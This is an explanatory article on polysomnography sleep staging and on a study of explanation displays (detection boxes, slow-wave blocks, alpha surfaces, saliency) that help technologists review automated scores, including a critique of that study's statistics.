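# What clinicians need explained when reviewing automated sleep-staging results

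## How a night of sleep is scored and how an automated score is reviewed

Polysomnography (PSG) is an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing and other body signals. Doctors use it to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea and narcolepsy. Before a doctor can interpret the recording, someone has to assign a sleep stage to every 30 seconds of it. Software can do this far faster than a person, but a trained person usually still checks the result. An explanation is anything shown beside the software's answer to help that person judge it, such as a marked waveform or a stated reason for doubt. Which explanations are useful depends on what the checker looks for in the signals and how long the check can take.

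### Signals and stages

Sleep staging uses three kinds of signal. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain waves through electrodes on the scalp, the electrooculogram (EOG) records eye movements, and the electromyogram (EMG) measures muscle tone at the chin. StatPearls' *EEG Normal Sleep* (2026) lists the usual EEG sites as the front, centre and back of the head, each measured against an electrode on the bone behind the opposite ear. The other channels, for breathing, blood oxygen and leg movement, help identify events such as apneas.

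A scorer assigns exactly one of five stages to each 30-second piece of the recording, called an epoch. The stages are Wake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, and N1, N2 and N3, which run from the lightest to the deepest non-REM sleep. An eight-hour night has 960 epochs. The scoring rules come from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) manual, which first appeared in 2007 and replaced a standard from 1968.

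Scorers classify an epoch mostly by looking for a few wave shapes. Alpha waves, at 8 to 13 cycles per second (Hz) at the back of the head, accompany relaxed wakefulness. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Summary of Updates v3* (2023) introduced the name "posterior dominant rhythm" for them, though most of the literature still uses "alpha". As a person falls asleep, alpha gives way to low-voltage activity of mixed frequency, mainly 4 to 7 Hz. A sleep spindle is a short burst at about 12 to 14 Hz. The scoring guide *episodic events in sleep* defines a K-complex as a sharp negative wave followed immediately by a positive one, together lasting more than half a second. Slow waves, or delta waves, are large and run at 0.5 to 2 Hz. Sawtooth waves have a notched outline; according to *Sleep Disorders Medicine* (2023), they usually accompany rapid eye movements and do not occur together with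 spindles and K-complexes.

The table condenses the adult rules as Lambert and Peter-Derex (2023), in *Spotlight on Sleep Stage Classification Based on EEG*, summarise them.

| Stage | What the epoch shows |
|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha waves for half the epoch, or signs such as blinking, reading eye movements, or rapid eye movements with high muscle tone |
| N1 | Low-voltage 4–7 Hz activity in place of alpha for at least half the epoch, sometimes with slow eye movements |
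| N2 | A K-complex or spindle in the first half of the epoch; later epochs stay N2 until an arousal or the signs of N3 or REM |
| N3 | Slow waves of 75 microvolts or more, peak to peak, for over 20% of the epoch (6 seconds) |
| REM | Low-voltage mixed activity without spindles or K-complexes, minimal chin muscle tone, and rapid eye movements |

Some epochs fit more than one row, and the manual settles those by an order of precedence. Hardarson, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Staging by the Book*, turned that order into a program that tests for N3 first, then Wake, REM, N2 and N1, and stops at the first rule the epoch satisfies. An epoch with two spindles and seven seconds of slow waves is therefore N3. The single label can hide features of other stages. Lambert and Peter-Derex show an N2 epoch that has the expected K-complex and spindles, but also sawtooth waves and a brief loss of muscle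 tone, which belong to REM. Alpha rhythm is the main sign separating Wake from N1, but roughly one person in ten produces none on closing the eyes, so the scorer has to use other criteria for them.

### Who scores, and how long it takes

In a sleep laboratory, the technologist scores the recording, marking the sleep stages and then events such as arousals, apneas and leg movements. A physician uses that analysis to make the diagnosis. *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025) describes this division of labour. The physician's report uses quantities computed from the stages. The main ones are time in each stage, time taken to fall asleep, and time awake after first falling asleep (Phan and Mikkelsen, 2021, *Automatic Sleep Staging of EEG Signals*).

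Some scoring errors affect these numbers more than others. Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* that most measures of sleep apnea need only the total sleep time and the split between REM and non-REM. So for an apnea patient, mistaking N2 for N3 may not change anything the physician acts on, but mistaking Wake for N1 changes the total sleep time. In suspected narcolepsy, the physician wants to know whether REM comes unusually soon after sleep onset, so a few early epochs can matter more than the rest of the night.

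Estimates of the time needed to score a full night by hand range from one to three hours. Penzel and Salanitro (2025), in *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring*, estimate an hour and a half to two hours for an experienced technologist. One technologist interviewed by Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) for *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* reported spending five to ten seconds on a typical epoch and as little as one second on an easy one. At five to ten seconds each, 960 epochs take 80 to 160 minutes, which is roughly consistent with the 2025 estimate. This pace leaves little time for reading explanations. Spending five seconds on an explanation for every epoch would add 80 minutes to the review, about as long as scoring the night by hand at the faster pace.

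### What the software produces and what a reviewer can do with it

Most recent staging software is a neural network, a program trained on many recordings scored by people. It typically processes several neighbouring epochs together, much as a technologist looks at the epochs before and after. For each epoch it computes five probabilities, one per stage, which add up to 1. If they are 0.05 for Wake, 0.10 for N1, 0.60 for N2, 0.25 for N3 and 0 for REM, the automated score is N2, the most probable stage. Plotting these scores across the night gives the hypnogram, the step-shaped graph familiar to sleep physicians.

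The hypnogram shows only the most probable stage for each epoch and omits the probabilities of the other four. Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, argue that this misleads the reader. They would replace the hypnogram with a "hypnodensity" chart, which stacks the five probabilities in colour for every epoch. In their example, twelve technologists scored the same stretch of sleep, and six called it mostly N3, four mostly N2, and two a mixture. A majority vote makes the whole stretch N3, whereas the chart shows N3 at 0.6 and N2 at 0.4. Most of these researchers work for Philips, which makes the software they tested, but the disagreement in the example is among the human scorers and does not depend on the software.

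A technologist who reviews an automated score can accept it, change some epochs, or delete everything and start again. Changing some epochs is ordinary practice in many places. In *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, ten technologists ran the automatic analysis, then inspected and corrected it, a procedure meant to match common clinical practice. Deleting the score is also common, at least among the Korean technologists whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, and it eliminates any time savings.

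Bakker and colleagues found that their software agreed with the consensus of several scorers better than individual scorers did, and they conclude that its output needs no manual adjustment. Penzel and Salanitro are more cautious, citing a recent study at a single sleep centre in which two experienced scorers agreed well with each other but unexpectedly poorly with the software. A technologist can't tell from a good average over research recordings whether the software is scoring a particular patient's sleep accurately on the laboratory's own equipment, so checking is useful until there is another way to tell.

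### Cohen's kappa and macro-F1

Nearly every study of scoring reports one of two measures, because plain percentage agreement overstates a scorer's skill. Almost half of a typical night is N2, so a scorer who labeled every epoch N2 would be right almost half the time.

Suppose a technologist and a program score the same 100 epochs. The technologist scores 90 as N2 and 10 as N1. Of the technologist's 90 N2 epochs, the program scores 88 as N2 and two as N1. Of the 10 N1 epochs, it scores four as N1 and six as N2. The two sets of scores match on 92 of the 100 epochs.

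Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the technologist and the program had each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. The technologist used N2 for 90% of epochs and the program for 94%, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.46. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a widely used convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two scorers.

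Macro-F1 treats one score as the reference and asks how well the other recovers each stage. For a single stage,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the epochs correctly given that stage, $FP$ those wrongly given it, and $FN$ those that should have had it and did not. With the technologist as reference, N1 scores 8 / (8 + 2 + 6) = 0.50 and N2 scores 176 / (176 + 6 + 2) = 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the stages, 0.73. The ten N1 epochs weigh as much as the ninety N2 epochs, and the program's weakness on N1 shows. Some studies multiply the result by 100.

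### How far human scorers agree

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) pooled eleven studies of manual scoring in *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* and found an overall kappa of 0.76. Nikkonen and colleagues had ten technologists from seven centres score the same 50 nights. The most recent figures come from Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, who compared three scorers on 30 nights.

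| Kappa | Lee and colleagues | Nikkonen and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Wake | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| REM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Choi and colleagues' figures are far higher than the rest, although the columns are not strictly comparable because kappa varies with the number of scorers and the mix of patients. Their three scorers each had at least ten years' experience and reviewed the manual together before they began. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't prove that the joint session made the difference, but Nikkonen and colleagues' data are consistent with that explanation. Their three pairs of colleagues from the same centre had the highest kappas of all the pairs, at 0.78 to 0.85, while the lowest pair had a kappa of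 0.58. What counts as a correct score therefore depends partly on the centre.

The differences can be large. Over the same 50 nights, one of the ten technologists scored 2,659 minutes of N3 and another scored 6,373. All ten agreed on 48% of epochs. They all scored the same 141 epochs as N1, about 4% of those that the majority scored as N1.

Bakker and colleagues found that the share of epochs on which all scorers agreed fell from 46% with six scorers to 38% with nine and 32% with twelve. They take this to mean that most epochs are ambiguous. That seems a little strong, because a mistake by one of twelve scorers is enough to break unanimity. But even two scorers agreed on fewer than three-quarters of epochs.

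Researchers still need a reference to mark an automated score right or wrong, and for convenience they usually use the majority vote of several scorers. In Nikkonen and colleagues' data, 3.6% of epochs ended in a tie, which they broke using an arbitrary order of stages. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, had three technologists discuss 30 epochs on which they had disagreed. The three reached a unanimous decision every time, but those decisions matched the earlier majority vote with a kappa of only 0.54. These epochs were deliberately chosen to be hard, so the figure is not a good estimate for ordinary epochs. It does suggest that on the epochs where a reviewer most needs help, the majority vote does not reliably predict what the same people would decide after discussion.

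Low agreement between the software and a technologist therefore does not necessarily mean the software is wrong. For *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, a second person rescored 31 recordings without seeing the earlier results. The software and the first scorer had agreed poorly on 21 of them, so the selection, if anything, counted against the software. Even so, the first scorer agreed more with the software (average kappa 0.59) than with the second scorer (0.54). *From sleep staging to spindle detection* reports a similar result on other recordings, measured by macro-F1: pairs of human experts averaged 0.61, and a model averaged 0.67 against the same experts. A reviewer who overrules the software may be correcting an error or replacing one defensible reading with another.

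### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have tried five main ways of helping the reviewer tell those situations apart. Boxes or blocks on the signal mark detected waveforms, such as spindles, K-complexes or slow waves, so the technologist can check them against the trace. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of the signal that most influenced the model's answer, whether or not they match any shape in the manual. Confidence values show how strongly the model favours one stage over the others; with *SleepTransformer* (2021), low-confidence epochs can go to an expert for a closer look. A stated reason for ambiguity explains why two stages are both plausible, for instance that an epoch has spindles in one half and sawtooth waves in the other. Similar examples, used in *Building neural networks’ latent space to extract instance-based explanations for sleep staging* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and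 colleagues), are epochs shown beside the one on the screen because the model treats them as close to it.

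## Ten Korean technologists say what an automated score should explain

Developers usually decide for themselves what counts as a good explanation of their model, although they rarely share a background with the people who will read it. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) makes this complaint about medical software in general. To avoid this problem in sleep staging, Hwang and colleagues interviewed ten Korean technologists, watched one of them score over a month, and then spent two months designing a review tool with that technologist.

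The work followed three questions that Ribera and Lapedriza (2019) used to organise earlier research in *Can we do better explanations?*: why someone wants an explanation, what it should contain, and how the system should present it. The reasons for wanting one include verifying that a system works properly, improving it, learning from it and complying with the law. Ribera and Lapedriza assign verification mainly to developers and expect experts in a field to be more interested in learning from the system. Technologists reviewing a score don't fit this division well, because they are experts in the field whose task is to verify one answer after another, up to 960 for each night recorded.

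Barda and colleagues add the questions of who, when and where, because the user's available time and attention limit what an explanation can contain. Hwang and colleagues mention only "why", "what" and "how", although users' limited time also turned out to matter a great deal in their study. They addressed "why" through interviews, "what" through observation and "how" through design meetings, each in a separate phase.

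### The interviews

All ten technologists held a national licence and had experience scoring polysomnography. They worked at two tertiary hospitals and one secondary hospital. Four had less than five years' experience, averaging 1.75 years, and the other six averaged 12.5 years.

Two of the ten technologists had never used automated scoring, and the other eight preferred not to consult it. Even when their software filled in the stages automatically, those eight deleted them and scored every epoch themselves. Five of the ten named the lack of explanations as the main barrier, in addition to the software's mistakes. If the screen shows only "N2", the technologist has to search the epoch for spindles, K-complexes and slow waves to check it, which is the same work as scoring the epoch by hand.

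Eight of the ten wanted explanations tied to the EEG patterns that the scoring manual uses. "I need grounds that convince me," one said, adding that technologists train on the manual and that explanations should stay close to it. Another complained that some programs seem to follow procedures that differ from technologists' shared conventions. A third wanted to check that the software uses features such as spindles and alpha-wave amplitude.

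In these answers, the technologists ask for help finding the waveforms, so that they can judge the score from the signal, and separately for evidence that the software itself relied on those waveforms. A program could help find the waveforms without using them to score sleep, for example by running a good spindle detector beside a staging network that ignores spindles.

The five-of-ten result is probably more reliable than the eight-of-ten result because of how the interviewers worded their questions. In one sample question, they ask technologists who don't use automated scoring what is wrong with it, which leaves them free to name anything. In another, they ask technologists to imagine a program that scores everything and say in which context they would want explanations, which assumes that they want some. The interviewers also had an interest in the answers. Hwang and colleagues report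 that two of them, both from Looxid Labs, conducted the interviews and the observation. Looxid Labs, a Seoul company, helped fund the study and had already built the network behind the tool.

The interviews and observation sessions also concentrated narrowly on EEG, and the interviewers asked which of its features the technologists focus on. Technologists use eye movements and chin muscle tone as well, especially to recognise REM. The network processes a single EEG channel, so it could not have explained those signals whatever the technologists had said about them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

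### What one technologist looked for

Hwang and colleagues observed one participant, technologist A, in weekly one-hour meetings over a month. Technologist A scored epochs while thinking aloud, then went back over them and gave detailed reasons for each stage. The researchers compared these comments with the patterns listed in the manual and sorted the patterns by how technologist A used them. They identified three things a tool should explain.

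Some patterns are informative simply because they occur. Technologist A searched the whole epoch for spindles and K-complexes, and finding one was strong evidence of N2. For slow waves, the proportion of the epoch they fill matters, and technologists usually count them by eye. Technologist A also watched the amplitude of alpha waves, because it falls as a person passes from Wake into N1.

The technologists' account describes practice, and it departs from the written rules in places. Under those rules, a spindle or K-complex in the second half of an epoch can start N2 only from the next epoch. Later epochs can remain N2 without either, so a correctly scored N2 epoch may contain no spindle or K-complex for an explanation to cite.

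The rule for Wake differs even more from technologist A's account. It is based on whether alpha fills more than half of the epoch, so it depends on alpha's share of the time, like the rule for slow waves. Technologist A's habit gives much the same result, since someone who sees where the alpha fades can also see whether it lasted 15 seconds. But a different technologist might have put alpha in the second group, and the tool would then have displayed it differently.

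### How TRIER learns waveforms

Hwang and colleagues took their explanations from a sleep-staging network called TRIER. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2020) designed it so that its first layer would contain shapes a technologist would recognise.

The first layer of such a network consists of convolutional filters. Each filter is a short series of numbers that works as a template for a piece of signal. The network slides the filter along the EEG and calculates how well the signal matches it at each position. The result, called the activation, is normally a dot product, which means the network multiplies each number in the filter by the corresponding number in the signal and adds up the products.

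The dot product has a weakness when the aim is to learn shapes, which is that a large signal can score highly without matching well. Take a tiny filter with the values (−1, 2, −1). A stretch of signal with exactly the same values gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. A stretch with the values (−10, 10, 5) has a different shape, but gives 10 + 20 − 5 = 25. TRIER therefore learns its templates with cosine similarity, which divides out the size of both:

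$$o_i = \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i}{|\mathbf{w}|\,|\mathbf{x}_i|}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the filter, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the stretch of signal starting at position $i$, and $o_i$ is the activation. The exact copy now scores 1 and the larger stretch scores 0.68.

The second change limits which parts of the signal shape each filter. In ordinary training, every position a filter passes over contributes to its next adjustment. These contributions have different frequencies, so the filter ends up looking like noise. TRIER keeps only each filter's highest activation (1-max pooling), so only the best-matching stretch of signal contributes and the filter gradually takes on a distinct shape. Lee, Hwang and Lee then copied the finished filters into the first layer of existing staging networks and trained those networks as usual.

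They checked the result with DETOKS, a program that detects spindles and K-complexes. It found both patterns in the filters TRIER had prepared, though some of the K-complexes were false positives, and found neither in the ordinary filters. TRIER made little difference in one network whose filters covered only seven samples, or 0.07 seconds at 100 samples per second. Lee and colleagues suggest that a filter this short can't hold a waveform.

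The templates improved readability more than accuracy. On the 100-person part of ISRUC, a public collection of recordings from a hospital in Coimbra, the best version reached a macro-F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the same network without templates. Hwang and colleagues describe TRIER's performance as 0.7 to 0.8 on public data and comparable with human scorers. This is a little generous, because the best version reached only 0.60 on recordings from 25 people in Dublin.

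### Cleaning the filters

The design meetings took place once a week for two months and lasted two hours each. At the first meeting, technologist A recognised meaningful shapes in the filters but also saw fast noise and slow drift, and asked the researchers to remove these. For slow waves, the researchers removed the high frequencies. For spindles, they set everything outside the burst to zero. For K-complexes, they kept only the part containing the wave, then removed its high frequencies. They ended up with filters for seven patterns: alpha, theta (the 4–7 Hz activity typical of N1), slow waves, sawtooth waves, vertex sharp waves, spindles and K-complexes.

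Cleaning the filters made them easier to interpret, but it may have weakened their connection to the automated score, because a cleaned filter partly reflects a person's knowledge of what a K-complex should look like. If the network went on scoring with its original filters, a display made from the cleaned ones shows where the signal matches a good K-complex template, which is slightly different from what the network responded to. A first-layer activation could also have no effect on later layers. These displays therefore meet the technologists' first request, for help finding waveforms, much better than their second.

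For the second request, the researchers added saliency. TRIER calculates it as

$$\left|\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right|$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the EEG and $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the network's output. An epoch at 100 samples per second has 3,000 data points, and the formula gives each one a value: how much the output would change if the voltage at that point changed slightly. Lee, Hwang and Lee highlighted the regions around the ten highest values in several N2 epochs. The highlights fell on spindles with or without the templates, but on K-complexes only with them. These are a handful of illustrations, though, and they include no count of how often the highlights would miss.

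### Four displays

The researchers first plotted the activations as curves. Technologist A could not use them and asked for something "that can easily fit with my procedure." An activation curve has a value at every moment but no obvious relation to a scoring rule, so the reader has to decide what value is high enough and then relate it to something in the manual. The researchers had the software do this instead and gave each of the three things to be explained its own display.

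**Detection boxes** mark patterns whose presence matters. Where the activation of a spindle or K-complex filter is high enough, the tool draws a coloured box around that part of the EEG. The technologist only has to check whether the box contains the waveform. The box also shows where the waveform is, so the technologist can apply the rule about the first half of the epoch.

**Slow-wave blocks** show how much of the epoch slow waves occupy. The software converts each activation to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, then draws each run of 1s as a green block. Technologist A, who wanted to see each peak as a single object, could then count the blocks.

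**Alpha surfaces** show how alpha activity changes during an epoch. The tool plots the activations of the alpha filters directly, and technologist A saw them as a filled area that grows and shrinks. The area follows the size of the alpha waves because ordinary convolution is sensitive to amplitude. When a wave halves in size, so does its dot product with the filter. Cosine similarity, which was useful for learning the templates, would have hidden the change the technologist is looking for. If the surface stays broad for the first 17 seconds of an epoch and then collapses, alpha has filled more than half of the epoch and the epoch is Wake. If it collapses after 12 seconds, N1 is more likely. The surface is of little use for the one person in ten who produces no alpha.

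**Saliency highlights** colour the stretches of EEG with the highest saliency in pink, whatever they contain.

The raw activation plots had failed even though they held the same information as the boxes, blocks and surfaces, so technologist A's difficulty was mostly with how it was presented. Barda and colleagues found that nurses and physicians in a children's intensive care unit, judging displays for a model that predicts the risk of death, similarly favoured those that took less effort to process.

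### Counting to six seconds

The blocks can be useful at the boundary between N2 and N3. N3 requires slow waves for 20% of the epoch, or 6 seconds. *Is it time to revisit the scoring of slow wave (N3) sleep?* points out that a wave has to meet both the frequency and the amplitude limits to count.

Suppose the software scores an epoch as N3 and shows seven blocks. In the EEG under them, the technologist sees four slow waves of about 1 second each and three of about 0.6 seconds. Together they last 5.8 seconds, or 19% of the epoch, just short of the 20% required for N3. If there is a spindle in the first half, the epoch would be N2. Then the technologist notices another slow wave, 0.8 seconds long, that has no block because its activation was slightly below the threshold. It brings the total to 6.6 seconds, or 22%, so N3 was correct. Without the blocks, the technologist would have had to find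 all eight waves in the trace.

Counting blocks is only a shortcut, because slow waves vary in length. At 2 Hz a wave lasts half a second, so twelve fill 6 seconds, while at 0.5 Hz three are enough. An experienced technologist will allow for this without thinking about it.

Other differences between the blocks and the rule are harder to see on the screen. Technologist A asked for the fast components to be removed from the slow-wave filters because delta waves lie below 4 Hz. That is a common definition of delta, but the manual's limit for N3 is 2 Hz, so a filter cleaned this way can respond to a 3 Hz wave that should not count. Lee, Hwang and Lee also rescaled the EEG in the ISRUC recordings to a standard spread before giving it to the network. If the review tool does the same, a fixed threshold corresponds to different voltages in different patients, and a block does not guarantee an amplitude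 of 75 microvolts.

The choice of electrode adds to this. The ISRUC channel in the TRIER experiments was C4-A1, which records from the centre of the head. According to *From macro to micro*, the amplitude criterion for slow waves applies to the frontal electrodes, and the manual gives none for the alternative sites. *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* tells scorers to look for alpha at the back of the head. A central channel is a reasonable compromise for a network that uses only one, but it isn't where a technologist would look first for either pattern. The tool displays the patient's other EEG and eye-movement channels, so the technologist can check them, but the explanations appear only around the channel the network uses.

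### Why the filter menu failed

An early version of the tool had a menu from which the technologist could pick a pattern, such as spindles, and see where it appeared in the epoch. Technologist A predicted that others would skip the menu. Technologists typically spend five to ten seconds on an epoch, and only one second on an easy one, so even if the menu choice took just three seconds, scoring the epoch unaided would often be quicker.

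Showing every pattern at once would remove the menu, but similar versions crowded the screen and were hard to read. Hwang and colleagues settled on a third arrangement, in which the automated score determines which displays appear. When the software scores an epoch as N2, the technologist sees the N2 displays without clicking anything.

| Automated score | Displays the technologist sees |
|---|---|
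| Wake | Alpha surface, saliency highlights |
| N1 | Alpha surface, saliency highlights |
| N2 | Boxes around spindles and K-complexes, alpha surface, saliency highlights |
| N3 | Slow-wave blocks, saliency highlights |
| REM | Detection boxes, alpha surface, saliency highlights |

The rest of the screen is conventional. Two hypnograms run across the top, one for the software's stages and one for the technologist's, so the technologist can track the changes. A table on the right lists the stages by time.

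Technologist A found this version more usable than the earlier ones. That is useful evidence about speed, but it comes from one person who had by then spent weeks helping to shape the tool. Hwang and colleagues list the reliance on a single technologist as a limitation, and respond that the manual supports most of what technologist A said. This response works fairly well for the choice of waveforms but not for the screen layout, which the manual doesn't cover.

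### The missing evidence for the other stage

When the automated score determines which displays appear, the tool can leave out evidence that the score is wrong, and this problem is greatest at the N2/N3 boundary. The epoch in the earlier example, with two spindles and seven seconds of slow waves, is N3 under the manual. If the software scores it as N2, the tool draws boxes around the two spindles but shows no slow-wave blocks. The technologist checks the boxes, finds two good spindles, and has a plausible reason to accept the wrong score. The slow waves are still in the trace, but the technologist has to notice and measure them unaided.

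The opposite mistake is much easier to catch. If the software scores an N2 epoch as N3, the blocks appear, and the technologist can see that they add up to less than 6 seconds. A reviewer who relied on the displays would therefore correct more false N3 epochs than missed ones, and the night's N3 total would tend to be too low.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the choice between Wake and N1, because the alpha surface looks the same whichever of the two the software has chosen, and the technologist can read it either way. It does affect the choice between N1 and N2, because when the software misses a spindle and scores N1, it shows no box that would suggest N2.

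The saliency highlights could in principle fill the gap, since they appear for every stage and might fall on a slow wave in an epoch scored as N2. But the technologist could easily misread such a highlight. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a stretch of signal, not whether that stretch made N2 more or less likely. Most people would probably take a highlight beside a score of N2 as support for that score.

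Hwang and colleagues argue that the arrangement makes the displays better explanations because the technologist sees only information relevant to the prediction. That information is relevant only in a limited sense, because the designers linked the boxes to N2 in advance. When the software scores N2, the boxes appear around the spindles even if the spindles played no part in the score.

The missing explanation is what Barda and colleagues call a "why not" explanation. Ribera and Lapedriza list "Why did the system not do X?" as a separate question from why it did what it did. Such an explanation matters most when the reviewer disagrees with the software. A technologist who believes an epoch is N3 already knows that it contains spindles, and wants to know why the software did not count the slow waves. However, Ribera and Lapedriza also cite a study in which plain "why" questions proved the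 most important to users. On the many epochs where the technologist and the software agree, a second set of displays for "why not" explanations would only add clutter.

As a compromise, the tool could show the evidence for two stages only when the network's probabilities make both plausible. If the network gives N2 a probability of 0.60 and N3 a probability of 0.25, the tool could add the slow-wave blocks to the boxes. The network already computes everything needed for this. This approach would not help when the network gives the wrong stage a high probability, and someone would have to decide how close the two probabilities must be. In a test by Hwang and colleagues, the explanations did not help the other nine technologists catch more of the software's errors, and the researchers suggest adding information about uncertainty.

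## What the Korean explanations did to accuracy and error-catching

Hwang and colleagues tested the review tool on nine technologists, excluding Technologist A, who had helped design it. Adding explanations to the software's scores raised the nine technologists' accuracy by about one point out of 100, which may well be due to chance. The explanations did not help them catch the software's mistakes. Those with less than five years' experience seemed to gain more, but there were only four of them and the reported statistics are inconsistent.

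### How the test worked

The recordings came from the 100-person part of ISRUC, in which everyone had signs of a sleep disorder. Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 80 people, used ten to choose the best version and kept the last ten for the test. They took random 15-minute segments (30 epochs) from those ten nights and dropped any in which the sleep stage never changed. Technologists often skim stable sleep, so those segments would have been little use for testing the explanations.

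The researchers also presented single epochs in isolation. They intended this as a stress test, because a technologist who can't see the neighbouring epochs has to rely on the waveforms. But some epochs can't be scored by the manual without their neighbours, since an epoch may count as N2 only because of an earlier K-complex.

Each technologist scored every epoch twice, with a break between readings so that they would forget the first. For one part of the test set, they saw the software's stage with explanations in one reading and the stage alone in the other. For a different part, they used the full tool in one reading and no software in the other. Only the first comparison measures what the explanations add. The technologists could see whether explanations were on the screen and may have guessed what the researchers were hoping for. Hwang and colleagues list this lack of blinding as a limitation.

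### Explained and unexplained scores

The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, measured against the sleep stages in the ISRUC collection. The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the explanations made no difference. Hwang and colleagues set the significance threshold at .05.

| Technologists and epochs | Stage alone | Stage with explanations | P |
|---|---|---|---|
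| All nine, all epochs | 60.22 | 61.31 | .09 |
| Four with under five years' experience, all epochs | 56.75 | 60.59 | .05 |
| All nine, isolated epochs only | 46.55 | 50.28 | .03 |

The result for the isolated epochs has the lowest P value, but that task is the least like ordinary work. These epochs are also part of the overall average, so if they gained 3.73 points and the whole set gained 1.09, the 15-minute segments must have gained less than 1.09 and may have gained nothing.

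Macro-F1 is very unstable when calculated over 15 minutes. Suppose a segment has 20 epochs of N2, nine of N3 and one of N1, and a technologist's only mistake is scoring the N1 epoch as N2. They are right on 29 of 30 epochs, but the F1 for N1 is zero, so the macro-F1 is only 66. Correcting that epoch would raise it to 100. A difference of a point or two between averages can therefore come from very few decisions. For the same reason, Hwang and colleagues warn against comparing their results with those of whole-night studies.

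Most of the P values match the test statistics printed beside them only if the tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect improvement but not harm. Explanations can mislead people, so a two-sided test would be more appropriate, and it would give about .10 for the less experienced group and .05 for the isolated epochs. Hwang and colleagues also give P values of .17 for all participants and .02 for the less experienced group in their discussion, but .09 and .05 in their results. A two-sided test would explain the .17 but not the .02.

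These may be left over from an earlier analysis. In the abstract that Hwang and colleagues submitted in March 2021, the overall improvement was from 60.20 to 62.71, more than twice the published improvement.

### The comparison with no software

The technologists did far better with the full tool than with no software. Macro-F1 rose from 43.23 to 68.04 for all nine (P=.004), and from 39.52 to 70.58 for the less experienced, though this comparison included only three of them (P=.05). Most of this improvement probably came from seeing the software's answer, since adding explanations to that answer helped little in the other comparison. The two comparisons used different epochs, so subtracting one result from the other would not show exactly how much the explanations contributed.

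The technologists' scores without software were also unusually poor. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.35, compared with 0.76 in Lee and colleagues' pooled analysis of manual scoring studies. Short segments and isolated epochs account for some of this. Missing signals probably account for more, because Hwang and colleagues considered only EEG in the scoring, and most participants struggled to judge epochs that the software had scored as REM. A technologist with a full recording would need the software's answer less.

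Hwang and colleagues do not report the software's own macro-F1 on the test epochs, so it is unclear whether the technologists' review improved its scores. In the original TRIER experiments, Lee and colleagues obtained a macro-F1 of 71 to 75 on this part of ISRUC, depending on the network. Those figures are for longer recordings and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a technologist who accepted every score could have done about as well as the group.

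### The software's 121 mistakes

The network was wrong on 121 of the 392 test epochs, or 31%. Its usual error rate is probably lower, since Lee and colleagues' best version mislabelled about 23% of ISRUC epochs. Hwang and colleagues deliberately included wrong scores to see whether technologists would catch them. They expected explanations to help because they assumed a wrong score might come with a wrong explanation, such as a box around something that is not a spindle.

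The explanations did not significantly affect the share of errors that technologists noticed (P=.39) or the share they changed to the right stage (P=.76).

It is hard to establish how many errors the technologists noticed. Hwang and colleagues report the detection rate as "28.5% (112/392)" both with and without explanations, but there were only 121 errors to detect. If the technologists noticed 112 of these, they caught 93%, and explanations could hardly have helped them catch more. It is much more likely that they noticed 28.5% of the 121, catching about 34 and missing about 87. The less experienced technologists' detection rates were close to that, at 27.19% without explanations and 30.52% with them.

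The share of errors that technologists changed to the right stage was 15.68% without explanations and 16.42% with them. That is about 19 or 20 errors if the percentages are of all 121, or five or six if they are only of the errors technologists noticed. Either way, most of the software's errors remained in the final score.

Some of those errors may have been defensible, because "wrong" here means only that the score differed from the dataset's label. This makes the low detection rate less alarming, but it doesn't explain why adding explanations left the rate unchanged, since the epochs were the same with and without them. A better reason is that a wrong score can come with a good explanation, such as boxes around real spindles in an epoch that should be N3.

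If explanations did improve accuracy on the isolated epochs, they probably did so without exposing more errors. Reviewers can also lower their accuracy by changing correct scores, so an explanation that persuades them to leave a correct score alone would raise macro-F1 even if they caught no more errors. Hwang and colleagues do not report how many correct scores the technologists changed, so their data can't confirm this, but it would fit what the technologists said afterwards.

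### Agreement on the wrong answer

Explanations raised the average kappa between pairs of technologists from 0.57 to 0.60 over all epochs (P=.07) and from 0.51 to 0.57 on isolated epochs (P=.002). The average kappa was 0.35 without software and 0.77 with the full tool (P<.001).

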